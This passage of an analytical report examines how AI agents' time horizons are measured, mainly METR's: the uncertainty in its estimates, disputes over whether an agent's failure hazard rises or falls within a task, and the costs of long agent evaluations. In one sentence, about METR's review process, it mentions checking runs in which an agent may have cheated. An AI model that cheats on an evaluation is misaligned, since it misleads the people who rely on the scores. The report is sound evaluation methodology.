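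The suite had no task longer than 30 hours, and with a horizon of 12 hours and β = 1, the model would still succeed at 29% of tasks of that length. The data therefore covered little of the range in which the model would usually fail. At 30 hours, the predicted success rate is 69% if the horizon is 66 hours and 15% if it is 5.3 hours, so even a modest number of tasks of that length would separate these two possibilities. Shorter tasks would separate them much less well. At one hour, the predicted rates are 99% and 84%.

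Results on very short tasks can push the estimate in the wrong direction. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on them, so a few unexpected failures make the whole curve shallower. METR tested this by counting all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, although a better record on easy tasks should not make a model look weaker. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

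A handful of tasks at the upper end can have a larger effect. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to seven hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. METR concluded that the drop probably just shows how much a few tasks can matter. Running those five tasks more often would not have made the estimate less dependent on them.

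### Errors in the lengths themselves

The evaluator knows exactly how many records the database task contains, but METR has to estimate how long its tasks take people. It found that about 80% of single human attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of four. Of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1, only five had measured human times.

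The bootstrap treats all these lengths as exact. The lengths of some of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, and success on those tasks makes a model's horizon look too long. One correction that METR tried lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%, to seven hours and 38 minutes, though METR considers the size of this effect very uncertain. Capping all lengths at eight hours lowered the horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%.

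ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole analysis, which widened the intervals by 14%. This is small compared with the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, but it covers only errors that partly cancel out across tasks. If all the human times were too high or too low by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so the known corrections do not all change the horizons in the same direction.

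### The dispute over long tasks

Before the intervals became this wide, critics had already complained that there were too few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* argues that with only 14 tasks in the relevant range of lengths, one or two more successes can raise a model's horizon considerably. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning problems, so a company could also raise its models' horizons by training on more tasks of those kinds. More repeats would not fix either problem. Another critique, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, called for a larger suite.

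METR largely agrees about the precision. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) published the view of one of the original paper's main authors that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. METR called the intervals in version 1.1 "still very wide" and said it was working on more long tasks. In its later review of the statistics, it said the choice of tasks was the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of the choice of curve, and often had an effect of a factor of two in either direction. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the old suite.

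METR defends the method partly by arguing that the intervals already include this uncertainty, since most of the reasonable alternative analyses it tried gave estimates inside them. This answers the charge that the method hides its imprecision, but the intervals are still too wide to show whether a model's horizon is six hours or 60.

Long tasks are also hard to produce. In the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, one commenter estimates that the existing, incomplete human times took several researcher-years to collect. METR cannot avoid this work by adding more items, as in the database example, because it counts solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. A long task must be hard for people to divide up, such as debugging a complex system in which every repair reveals new problems.

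Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that many such tasks are months or years long. Large software projects usually consist of pieces that several people can work on separately, so the concept of a time horizon may begin to stop being meaningful at that scale. A colleague therefore proposed measuring how long a team would need. This is a reason for an evaluator interested in long lists of similar work to set target lengths in steps rather than human time.

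### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the earlier suite. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

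The update also includes more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks address the criticism that the suite covers only a few kinds of problem, but when people judge the results, their disagreements add another source of variance. To estimate it, an evaluator needs several people to score the same output, just as estimating W requires several runs on the same instance.

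## What a curve of success against length can and cannot show

METR's data show how an agent's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. Some analysts have also used the shape of that fall to infer whether an agent that has gone an hour without a fatal mistake becomes more or less likely to make one, that is, whether its hazard rises or falls during the task.

### The case for a falling hazard

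The half-life model that Ord proposed in 2025 assumes a constant hazard. In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a more general formula from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machines run before they fail. This *Weibull curve* has an additional shape parameter, k:

success rate = 2^(−(t/T)^k),

where t is the time a human needs for the task and T is the agent's 50% horizon. If k is 1, this is the half-life model. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, it rises, as it does for an ageing machine. With k = 0.6, for example, the hazard after an hour is 40% of what it was after six minutes. These are the success rates for three values of k when the 50% horizon is one hour:

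| k | 6-minute tasks | 1-hour tasks | 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 50% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.37 | 74% | 50% | 22% |

Hamilton estimated k at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models of the time. It was significantly below 1 for every model, which convinced Ord in February 2026 that the hazard declines. Ord noted that a better fit alone would prove little, because a formula with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The lower k for people would also explain why they do better on very long tasks than agents with the same 50% horizon.

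Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, which suggested a low, human-like k. Ord was puzzled to find that its estimated k was similar to that of other models, and suspected that the data for any single model were too noisy.

### Mixing easy and hard tasks

Hamilton's fit treats results from different tasks as stages of a single task. But METR runs each task at only one length, and its four-hour tasks are not longer versions of its 15-minute tasks. Mixing easy and hard tasks can make a constant hazard look like a falling one, as an earlier example showed.

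The effect can be large. Suppose half the tasks at every length are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of four hours. The last column shows the half-life that would produce the average success rate if all tasks were equally hard.

| Human time | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | All tasks | Apparent half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 50% | 96% | 73% | 33 minutes |
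| 1 hour | 6% | 84% | 45% | 52 minutes |
| 4 hours | Almost 0% | 50% | 25% | 2 hours |

The apparent half-life nearly quadruples between 15 minutes and four hours, because almost all the successes at four hours come from the easy tasks. A Weibull curve through the averages at those two lengths has a k of 0.53, which looks like a steeply falling hazard. Zhao also got 0.53 from simulated data with constant hazards and a different mix of difficulties.

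Zhao proves a more general result about METR's logistic curve, whose steepness is β. If tasks vary enough in difficulty, any value of k within tasks can produce the same curve, provided it is at least β. With β = 0.8, the hazard within every task could be falling (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising (k = 2), and measuring the curve more precisely would not show which. Likewise, a Weibull fit with a shape of 0.6 shows only that k within tasks is at least 0.6.

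When the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, β is 1 or less, and a constant hazard within each task is always a possible explanation of the curve. Zhao estimated β at 1 or less for 17 of 32 models in version 1.0 of METR's data and for 19 of 20 in version 1.1.

### What a second run adds

Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish between these explanations. If the hazard is constant within each task, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task with the same hazard succeeds, because the total risk is the same. In the example, that chance is 36%.

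If all tasks of the same length were equally hard and a falling hazard had produced the curve, the result of one run would not help predict the result of the next. The probability that both one-hour runs succeed would then be 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%.

| Human time | One run succeeds | Both succeed (mixed difficulty, constant hazard) | Both succeed (equal difficulty, falling hazard) |
|---|---|---|---|
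| 15 minutes | 73% | 58% | 53% |
| 1 hour | 45% | 36% | 20% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 13% | 6% |

The difference also matters when deciding whether to retry a failed task. A second attempt at a failed one-hour task succeeds 18% of the time if such tasks differ in difficulty as in the example, and 45% of the time if they are all equally hard.

Zhao extends this to other values of k, in a model where each task has its own difficulty but k is the same for all. Two runs carry twice the risk of one. Because risk builds up in proportion to tᵏ, a single run carries the same doubled risk on a task that is 2^(1/k) times as long. If P₁(t) is the chance that one run succeeds at length t, and P₂(t) is the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed, then

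P₂(t) = P₁(2^(1/k) × t).

The factor 2^(1/k) is 4 if k is 0.5, 2 if k is 1 and about 1.4 if k is 2. An evaluator can plot both curves and calculate k from the horizontal distance between them. If the agent always solves some tasks and always fails the rest, the two curves coincide.

If the hazard is constant, the 50% horizon for four successes in a row should be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's runs by Merlet Echavarría in which the ordinary horizon was only 2.3 to 2.4 times as long, on average across the models. In Zhao's model, this ratio implies a k of about 1.6, which means the hazard rises. Merlet Echavarría, however, used the ratio to measure reliability and did not study the hazard.

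The method also assumes that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length and that repeated runs are independent. If several runs start together and the same server fault stops them all, their results agree for a reason unrelated to the task. This makes the agent's k appear higher than it is.

### Zhao's reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao applied this method to the two public releases of METR's data, which contain 41,629 runs on 170 tasks and 24,008 runs on 228 tasks. Most of the tasks in the first release are also in the second, so the two are not independent tests. This table covers models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes and shows how many had a 95% interval for k entirely above 1:

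| Runs used | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs on the same task | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from batches started at different times | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, but only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The estimate of k for GPT-5 from all pairs was 3.7 in version 1.0 (interval 2.1 to 8.5) and 2.2 in version 1.1 (1.3 to 3.8). No model had an interval entirely below 1 in any of the main analyses, so Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard. This does not prove that the hazard never falls.

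The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker than the first row suggests. In version 1.1, it disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that people completed under timed conditions. Zhao had several possible explanations but could not confirm any. Comparing runs from different batches guards against faults in one batch, but not problems shared by all batches. Zhao's test for extra agreement within batches would usually have missed a modest correlation.

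The analysis also assumes that METR's logistic curve has the right shape and that decisions to rerun tasks did not depend on the results. Neither assumption can be verified from the data. The intervals are also not adjusted for the large number of comparisons. Random error in the human times is less of a concern, because in Zhao's model it either leaves the estimate of k unchanged or makes it too low.

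Zhao also describes an anonymous paper, submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR, that independently reached a similar conclusion. It used repeated runs to estimate how task difficulty varies, without assuming a particular formula for that variation. The corrected values of k were above 1. The paper supports the analysis but adds no new evidence about agents, because it also used METR's data.

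### Why final results cannot test the prefix assumption

Even if these conditions hold, k describes the hazard within a task only if the prefix assumption is true, meaning that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. The paired-length experiments described earlier show that this assumption can be false.

Final results usually cannot reveal such a failure. Suppose two agents have the same pass rates on databases with 50 and 100 faulty records, and every database is equally hard:

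| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Passes 50-record tasks | 80% | 80% |
| Still correct at record 50 of a 100-record task | 80% | 60% |
| Passes 100-record tasks | 50% | 50% |

In the 100-record task, agent C goes wrong in 20% of runs during the first half and in 37.5% of the remaining runs during the second. Agent D goes wrong in 40% of runs during the first half and in 17% of the remaining runs during the second. The risk rises for C and falls for D, but both pass 50% of their runs. An evaluator who records only whether each run passed therefore cannot tell them apart, however many times the task is repeated.

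Zhao proves that this problem is general. If success on each instance never rises with length, one can always construct a model that satisfies the prefix assumption and predicts exactly the same final results.

Final results can contradict the assumption that short tasks are simply the first parts of long ones, but only in special cases. A higher success rate on longer tasks would contradict it, as would some patterns across repeated runs. For example, suppose an agent always solves half of the short tasks and never solves the rest, but succeeds in half of its runs on each long task. Its average success rate is 50% at both lengths, but under the assumption it would have to complete some long tasks after failing their first parts.

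The more likely failure is that early steps are harder in longer tasks, which only makes the curve steeper. Suppose k is 0.8 within every task, so the hazard falls, but the risk built up by any given minute also grows with the task's total length raised to the power 0.7. Success then declines with length as if k were 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. Repeated runs also give 1.5, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that the hazard rises.

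Zhao found a bias in this direction on the arithmetic chains. With Qwen3-8B at its recommended settings, the final results at different lengths gave a k of 7.5, while the same method applied to errors within 48-step runs gave 4.2. All five comparisons of this kind pointed the same way, as did only one of 240 simulations in which the prefix assumption was true. Zhao did not estimate the size of the bias because the estimates from final results often reached the method's upper limit.

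METR's data do not support the claim that the hazard falls within tasks. The repeated runs are better evidence for a rising hazard, but they could also mean that tasks which take people longer are harder for agents from the start.

### Equal multiples of length are not equal gains

The relationship between human time and difficulty for AI is uneven. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks with methods from educational testing. Their model gives each AI an ability and each task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between the two. METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Their model replaces this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve shared by all the AIs.

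In one study, difficulty barely increased with task length between 2 and 30 minutes but rose roughly in a straight line outside that range. An AI whose 50% horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both horizons grew tenfold.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their model by dividing the task families into five groups and predicting each group's results from the other four. On average, the flexible curve predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The horizon estimates for some of these AIs moved outside METR's original 95% intervals.

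This also makes it harder to read the curve as a record of what happens during a single task. On that reading, agents would make few fatal mistakes between the second and thirtieth minute and many more afterwards. It seems more likely that METR's tasks of two to thirty minutes differ little in difficulty for AI.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their ability scores, once rescaled, were almost identical to METR's horizon estimates. METR's plot may therefore be a good measure of relative ability, even where its figures in minutes are misleading. ErnestScribbler similarly found that treating the human times differently could change the horizons considerably but changed their doubling time by less than 10%.

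### 80% and 99% horizons

The 50% horizon comes from the middle of the curve, where different formulas tend to agree. Horizons at higher success rates depend more on which formula the analyst chooses. These four curves all have a 50% horizon of one hour:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 19 minutes | 52 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Logistic, β = 1 | 15 minutes | 36 seconds |
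| Logistic, β = 0.8 | 11 minutes | 12 seconds |

The 80% horizons differ by a factor of two and the 99% horizons by a factor of about 17. Hamilton's Weibull and logistic curves fitted METR's data about equally well, but according to Ord, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon was only a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

METR compared its curve with about ten alternatives. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. METR also found that an error had made its fitted curves slightly too shallow. Correcting it in March 2026 lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the 50% horizon also depends on the curve, especially for models near the limit of the task suite.

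Horizons between 2 and 30 minutes are even harder to estimate because they lie in the flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found. Success hardly changes with length there, so a small error in the success rate produces a large error in the horizon.

An 80% horizon can mean more than one thing. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss distinguishes the length at which an AI solves 80% of randomly chosen tasks from the length at which it has an 80% chance of solving a task of typical difficulty. In the two-group example, the first length is ten minutes. The second would be 19 minutes if the typical task is midway between the groups, with a half-life of one hour.

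In Moss's model of METR's data, the gap was much larger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes for typical tasks and less than one minute for random ones. Moss first argued that METR's figures, such as 15 minutes for this model, described typical tasks and so were far too high for practical use. Researchers who work on METR's analysis replied that METR fits its curve to all tasks, so its figures come closer to describing random tasks, and Moss withdrew that part of the criticism.

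One of these researchers had built a similar model whose 80% horizons for recent AIs were about twice METR's. The results may disagree because Moss included tasks whose human times were only estimated, which makes difficulty seem to vary more. An 80% horizon is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the formula and the kind of task it refers to.

An evaluator can measure high success rates directly instead of relying on a formula, but this takes many tasks. If an agent passes 300 independently chosen tasks of the same length without a failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate at that length is at least 99%.

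### What evaluators can record

Evaluators can resolve much of the dispute about the hazard by recording more than the final result. Each kind of data answers a different question:

| What the evaluator records | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Final results, one run per instance | Average success at each length, and a lower limit on k in Zhao's model |
| Final results, repeated runs | How much instances differ, and k if the prefix assumption and the other conditions hold |
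| Checkpoints in repeated runs of one length | Whether the risk rises or falls during runs of that length |
| Checkpoints on prefix-comparable tasks, with different instances at each length | Whether early steps are harder on average in longer tasks |
| The same checkpoints, with the same instances at two lengths | Whether early steps become harder on the same instances |

For the database task, the evaluator could save a copy of the database after record 50 of every 100-record run. Suppose in 45% of pairs of runs on the same database, both runs are still correct at that point. If the hazard on each database were constant throughout the run, 45% of runs would also be correct at record 100. If only 30% are, the second half must be riskier than the first on at least some databases. This check needs repeated, independent runs, but not the prefix assumption.

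The evaluator could also test the prefix assumption by running some of the same databases with a target of 50 records. The two versions must be prefix-comparable. The evaluator should choose the checkpoint before seeing any results and mix the short and long runs in one random order, as Zhao did.

The average difference between the two lengths can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose an agent's success rate at record 50 falls from 100% to 50% on one database in the longer task, and rises from 50% to 100% on another. The average change is zero, although both databases changed. With at least two runs per database at each length, the evaluator can estimate the squared change instead. If c of m runs are correct at the checkpoint in the short task and d of m in the long one, the estimate for that database is

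[c(c − 1) + d(d − 1)] / [m(m − 1)] − 2cd/m².

The average of this estimate over many databases is close to zero if the longer target makes no difference on any of them, and close to 0.25 if the databases change as in the example. The estimate for a single database is very noisy and can be negative.

Adding even longer tasks, as Kinniment and colleagues did in November 2026, extends the curve but cannot replace these checks if each task still has only one length. For real software work, an evaluator could take a long task with a natural milestone, such as repairing a program before adding a feature, and give the agent only the repair in some runs. Both versions would need the same files, tools and instructions for the repair, and a checker would have to test the repair before the agent started on the feature.

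## What a grid of long runs costs

Repeats, checkpoints and tests of the same instances at two lengths all need extra runs, and the longest runs are the most expensive. Someone planning a grid therefore has to know how the cost of a run changes with its length.

### The parts of the bill

If every cell has m instances and r runs per instance, the grid costs

total = m × r × Σ c(a, N) + F.

c(a, N) is the average cost of one run by agent a at target length N, and the sum covers every combination of agent and length. F is the cost of making the tasks, checking the results and, if the evaluator measures length in human time, paying people to do the tasks. If all runs cost the same, the first part is agents × lengths × instances × runs per instance × cost per run. At $5 per run, the example grid would cost $1,080 for two agents.

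F can be larger than the cost of the runs. ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) has 134 tasks, including scientific problems, large software projects and mathematical proofs. Human experts take an estimated 57 hours per task on average. Paying one expert per task $100 an hour for a single attempt would cost about $770,000. The database task avoids this expense because its length is measured in records.

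Checking can also be expensive when a program can't do it. In PaperBench, agents try to replicate machine-learning papers, and another model grades the results. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a run with OpenAI's o1 costs about $400 in model charges. Grading it costs $66 with the small model o3-mini and would cost about $830 with o1.

A grid of runs also takes staff time. METR makes about 1,000 runs per model, which should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because METR first has to choose and adjust a scaffold, infrastructure breaks, and several reviewers check runs in which the agent may have cheated. The environment can also be slow, though a small database responds almost immediately. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) found that interaction with the environment took 34% of the evaluation time on the web benchmark WebArena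 and 41% on τ²-bench, where a second model plays the customer.

### Why a run's cost can grow faster than its length

A scaffold that keeps the whole conversation sends it to the model again at every call. Suppose each step takes one call and adds 1,000 tokens. The first call reads 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000, and so on, so a run of N steps reads

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + N) = 500 × N × (N + 1) tokens.

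| Steps | Tokens read per run | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.3 million | 1% |
| 100 | 5.1 million | 5% |
| 200 | 20 million | 19% |
| 400 | 80 million | 75% |

Doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples the amount of text the model has to read. If each target length is double the previous one and every length gets the same number of runs, the longest runs account for about three quarters of the total cost.

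Spending in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* nearly followed this pattern. If every agent worked at a steady pace for the full three hours, the formula would put 11% of the reading in the first hour, 33% in the second and 56% in the third. Li and colleagues estimated that the shares of spending were 18%, 31% and 51%. Runs that finished early probably explain part of the difference. Because most solves came early, spending per solved task rose from $90 in the first hour to $708 in the third.

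Failed runs make long cells even more expensive, because an agent that can't finish often continues until it reaches its limit. GPT-6 Astra's runs cost $101 on average when it solved the task and $664 when it did not. For each of the 15 models, 83% to 99% of the spending went to tasks the model never solved. In a length-controlled grid, the share of failed runs usually rises with the target length, so the average cost per run may grow even faster than the formula predicts.

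### Caching and summarising

Many providers keep a processed copy of the conversation, called a cache, and charge less for text that has not changed since the last call. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, calculate the price of a call as

cost = (I − R − W) × p_I + R × p_R + W × p_W + O × p_O.

I is the total number of input tokens, R the number read from the cache, W the number written to it, and O the number of output tokens. Each p is the price of one token of the corresponding kind.

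If new input costs $5 per million tokens and cached input costs $0.50, caching cuts the cost of the 400-step run from $401 to $42 and the 50-step run from $6.38 to $0.86. These figures ignore output and any extra charge for writing to the cache. The 400-step cell's share of the total doesn't change much. It is still 74%, because the amount of cached input also grows with the square of the run's length.

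Li and colleagues applied no cache discount, so their dollar figures are upper bounds. If 90% of the input had come from a cache at 10% of the usual price, the input would have cost 81% less.

Published costs can also be wrong. Srinivasan and Menzies used token logs to recalculate the cost of 333 evaluations on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results. The median published cost was correct, but one was 11.7 times too high ($489 instead of $42), apparently because the log had counted cached tokens twice. Others were five times what the same runs would cost at current prices, because OpenAI had since cut the price of o3. Evaluators should therefore publish the four token counts along with the dollar amount.

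Summarising the conversation changes how cost grows with run length. If the scaffold replaces the conversation with a 10,000-token summary whenever it reaches 100,000 tokens, a 400-step run reads about 21 million tokens instead of 80 million, and the cost of further steps is roughly proportional to their number.

However, the agent can reread everything in the runs of 50 and 100 steps and has to rely on summaries only in the longer runs, so a fall in success beyond 100 steps could come from the summaries alone. *EdgeBench* tested Claude Opus 4.8 with a scaffold that compressed the conversation at either 200,000 or one million tokens, and the higher limit helped the model retain what it had learned.

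Starting a new conversation partway through the work also saves rereading the earlier one, but the evidence on how this affects performance is mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which several shorter coding sessions could outperform one long session with the same total budget. *EdgeBench* found that agents did better with one continuous run than with independent restarts. The evaluator should choose how the scaffold handles long conversations before setting the target lengths, and record when each summary or restart happened.

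### What long evaluations have cost

The 1,145 runs of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* cost an estimated $48.41 each on average, or about $55,000 in total. Running each model five times on every task instead of once would therefore cost about $277,000.

GPT-6 Astra would account for more than half of that cost. Running all 77 tasks cost about $285 with Hunyuan hy4, $5,200 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $30,581 with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra used only 18% more tokens per task than GPT-5.6 Sol, but each token cost about five times as much. Five runs per task with the other 14 models would cost about $127,000.

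Other published totals show how much the cost of a run depends on the task. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost of running three leading models once on SWE-bench Verified. The robot figure in the table comes from *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), and the next three come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*.

| Evaluation | Runs | Total cost | Cost per run |
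|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, one model | 500 | $715–$935 | $1.43–$1.87 |
| Simulated robot tasks, six models | 1,800 | $4,936 | $2.74 |
| MLE-bench, one model, up to 24 hours per run | 75 | About $5,500 | $73 |
| PaperBench, one model, 12 hours per run | 20 | About $9,500 | $475 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, nine models | 21,730 | About $40,000 | $1.84 |
| *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, 15 models | 1,145 | About $55,000 | $48 |

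The totals cover different expenses. Those for MLE-bench and PaperBench include graphics processors for training models, and PaperBench's also includes grading. Cost also depends on the agent. Shi and colleagues report costs of $122 for GPT-5.5 and $1,305 for Claude 5 on GAIA's 165 questions, using the same scaffold. In another comparison, which cost $22,000, the most expensive agent configuration cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on the same tasks.

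Some evaluations take so long that running time alone limits how much they can test. *EdgeBench* gave five models three 12-hour runs on each task. That is 2,010 runs and 24,120 hours of agent time, out of about 38,000 hours in the whole study. Because resources were limited, the study collected less data on longer runs, using only 80 tasks and four models at 28 hours, and 18 tasks and two models at 72 hours.

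To limit costs, evaluators often cut repeated runs first. *Mid-Harness* (2026), which tests a way to improve command-line agents, used three runs per task because each repeat needs a fresh environment and a new series of model calls. Running each task eight times on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard would raise its cost from about $40,000 to $320,000.

### Information per dollar

A single run gives the most information about a constant hazard at the task length where the agent succeeds about 20% of the time. But several shorter runs may give more information in total and cost less than one long run.

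The table applies the earlier formula for the information in a run to an agent that gets 99% of records right. It shows what the evaluator needs to estimate the hazard from pass/fail results alone, with a standard error of a quarter of the hazard's value. As before, each record takes one call and adds 1,000 tokens.

| Target length | Runs needed | Records in all runs | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
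| 10 | 167 | 1,670 | 9 million |
| 25 | 72 | 1,810 | 24 million |
| 50 | 41 | 2,070 | 53 million |
| 100 | 27 | 2,740 | 139 million |
| 200 | 26 | 5,120 | 515 million |

If cost rises in proportion to the number of records, getting the same precision from runs of ten records costs about 40% less than from runs of 100. If the model rereads the whole conversation, the shorter runs cost about one-fifteenth as much.

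A fixed cost per run makes the cheapest run length somewhat longer. Suppose that starting a run and exploring the database costs as much as correcting 20 records, and that the rest of the cost is proportional to the run's length. The cheapest length is then about 50 records.

These calculations hold only if the hazard is constant. The agent in the earlier example, which makes no errors up to record 50 and has a 2% risk of error at each later record, would pass all 167 ten-record runs but only 36% of 100-record runs. Long runs are a poor way to measure a constant hazard, but they are worth doing because they can show that the hazard isn't constant.

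It therefore makes sense to do many short runs and enough long ones to check the prediction. For a given budget, the estimate of the average success rate over several lengths is most precise when the number of runs at each length is proportional to √(v/c), where v is the variance of a single result and c is the cost of a run. If two lengths have the same variance and one costs 16 times as much per run, it should get a quarter as many runs. This rule applies when each run uses a new instance that costs nothing to make. An evaluator who cares mainly about the longest length should give it more runs than the rule does.

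### Ending hopeless runs

Most of the money in long evaluations is spent on runs that fail, so ending those runs early could save a lot. Shi and colleagues trained two small programs to predict success and failure from a partial run, using signs such as repeated actions, error messages and test results. The training data came from other agents' finished runs on the same benchmark. When either prediction reached a set level of confidence, they ended the run and used the prediction as its score.

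On SWE-bench Verified, this ended 35% of runs early, and 95% of the predictions were correct. It saved 26% of the steps and 33% of the input tokens. The agents' success rates changed by 1.1 percentage points on average, and their ranking stayed almost the same. Across the study's three benchmarks, the recommended settings saved 18% to 26% of the steps.

The errors affected some agents more than others. Predictions of success were unreliable on Terminal-Bench and almost never came early on Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use, so the rankings on both used only predictions of failure. This rule can count a success as a failure but never the reverse, so agents that succeed more often have more successes it can misclassify. OpenHands with Claude Opus 4.5, one of the three best agents on Terminal-Bench, lost 4.6 points, compared with an average loss of 2.0. Savings were also smaller for agents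 with unfamiliar scaffolds.

Ending runs early could make success appear to fall faster with length than it does. This will happen if the program is more likely to give up on slow runs that would have succeeded, and such runs are more common at 100 records than at ten. An agent may also repair an error it has made, so ending a run is safe only when success has become impossible, for example because the agent has sent a forbidden email that it cannot take back. In other cases, the evaluator can let a random fifth of the runs marked as hopeless continue, and use them to estimate how many successes are lost by stopping early.

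*EdgeBench* tested a different saving, which was to predict the later scores of a whole group of runs. It fitted this curve to the average best score reached by time t:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β).

S_max is the score the curve approaches as time increases, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half that score, and β controls how steeply the curve rises. When fitted to only the first 6.5 hours, the curve predicted the average score over the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point out of 100 for each of the five models. Stopping at 6.5 hours would have saved 46% of the agent time.

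But these were averages over 134 tasks. Progress on individual tasks had long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs, so an evaluator can't use the method to decide which run to stop. The method also predicts how an agent's score grows with time on the same tasks, not how success changes as tasks get longer.

### Saving on lengths and repeats

An evaluator could run only the 100-record tasks and use checkpoints at records 10, 25 and 50 in place of the shorter ones. This saves 85 of every 185 records, or 46%. But when the model rereads the whole conversation, the saving is only about a quarter of the tokens, because the shorter tasks use relatively few.

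This shortcut is also valid only under the prefix assumption. In Zhao's paired experiments, it would have underestimated success at the shorter length by up to 31.5 percentage points. Leaving out the short runs also removes the data that could reveal this error.

Repeats add little where an agent always succeeds or always fails. It is therefore tempting to run each instance twice and add more runs only if the first two disagree. This biases the average if the evaluator pools all the runs. Suppose the true success rate on an instance is 80%, and a disagreement leads to three more runs. The first two runs both succeed 64% of the time and disagree 32% of the time. After a disagreement, the average over five runs is (1 + 3 × 0.8)/5 = 68%. The expected estimate is

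0.64 × 100% + 0.32 × 68% = 86%,

which is six points too high. For an instance with a true rate of 20%, the estimate would be six points too low, so instances would look more uniform than they are. The evaluator can avoid this bias by using only the first two runs for the success rate and the extra runs to study what varies. A simpler solution is to use a pilot to decide how many repeats each length needs, and then treat all instances at that length the same way.

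### Choosing runs adaptively

Someone who only wants to choose an agent doesn't need a precise score for every candidate. In *successive halving*, the tester spends the same amount on runs for each remaining agent, drops the half with the lower success rates, and repeats the process. Srinivasan and Menzies tested this by replaying 34 existing evaluations on 48 software tasks, which had cost about $5,400 in total. They aimed to choose, in 80% of cases, an affordable agent that the full data could not distinguish statistically from the best affordable one. Successive halving reached this target for $354, or 6.6% of the total, while choosing tasks at random took $756.

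These savings depend on a lenient target. The full data could not separate 40% of the pairs of evaluations. Even with a quarter of the full budget, successive halving chose the highest-scoring affordable agent only 60.5% of the time. The replay also assumed that the evaluator knew each run's cost in advance. Without that knowledge, successive halving was the cheapest method on four of the seven benchmarks, rather than cheapest or tied for cheapest on all seven.

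Another way to save money is to run only tasks of medium difficulty, on which agents differ most. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that this makes agent benchmarks 2 to 3.5 times cheaper while largely preserving the ranking, compared with 100 to 200 times for tests with fixed questions and answers. In the software evaluations, however, medium-difficulty tasks cost $2.59 per attempt and the hardest cost $4.38, so using only the medium-difficulty tasks underestimated the cost of the full benchmark by 20%.

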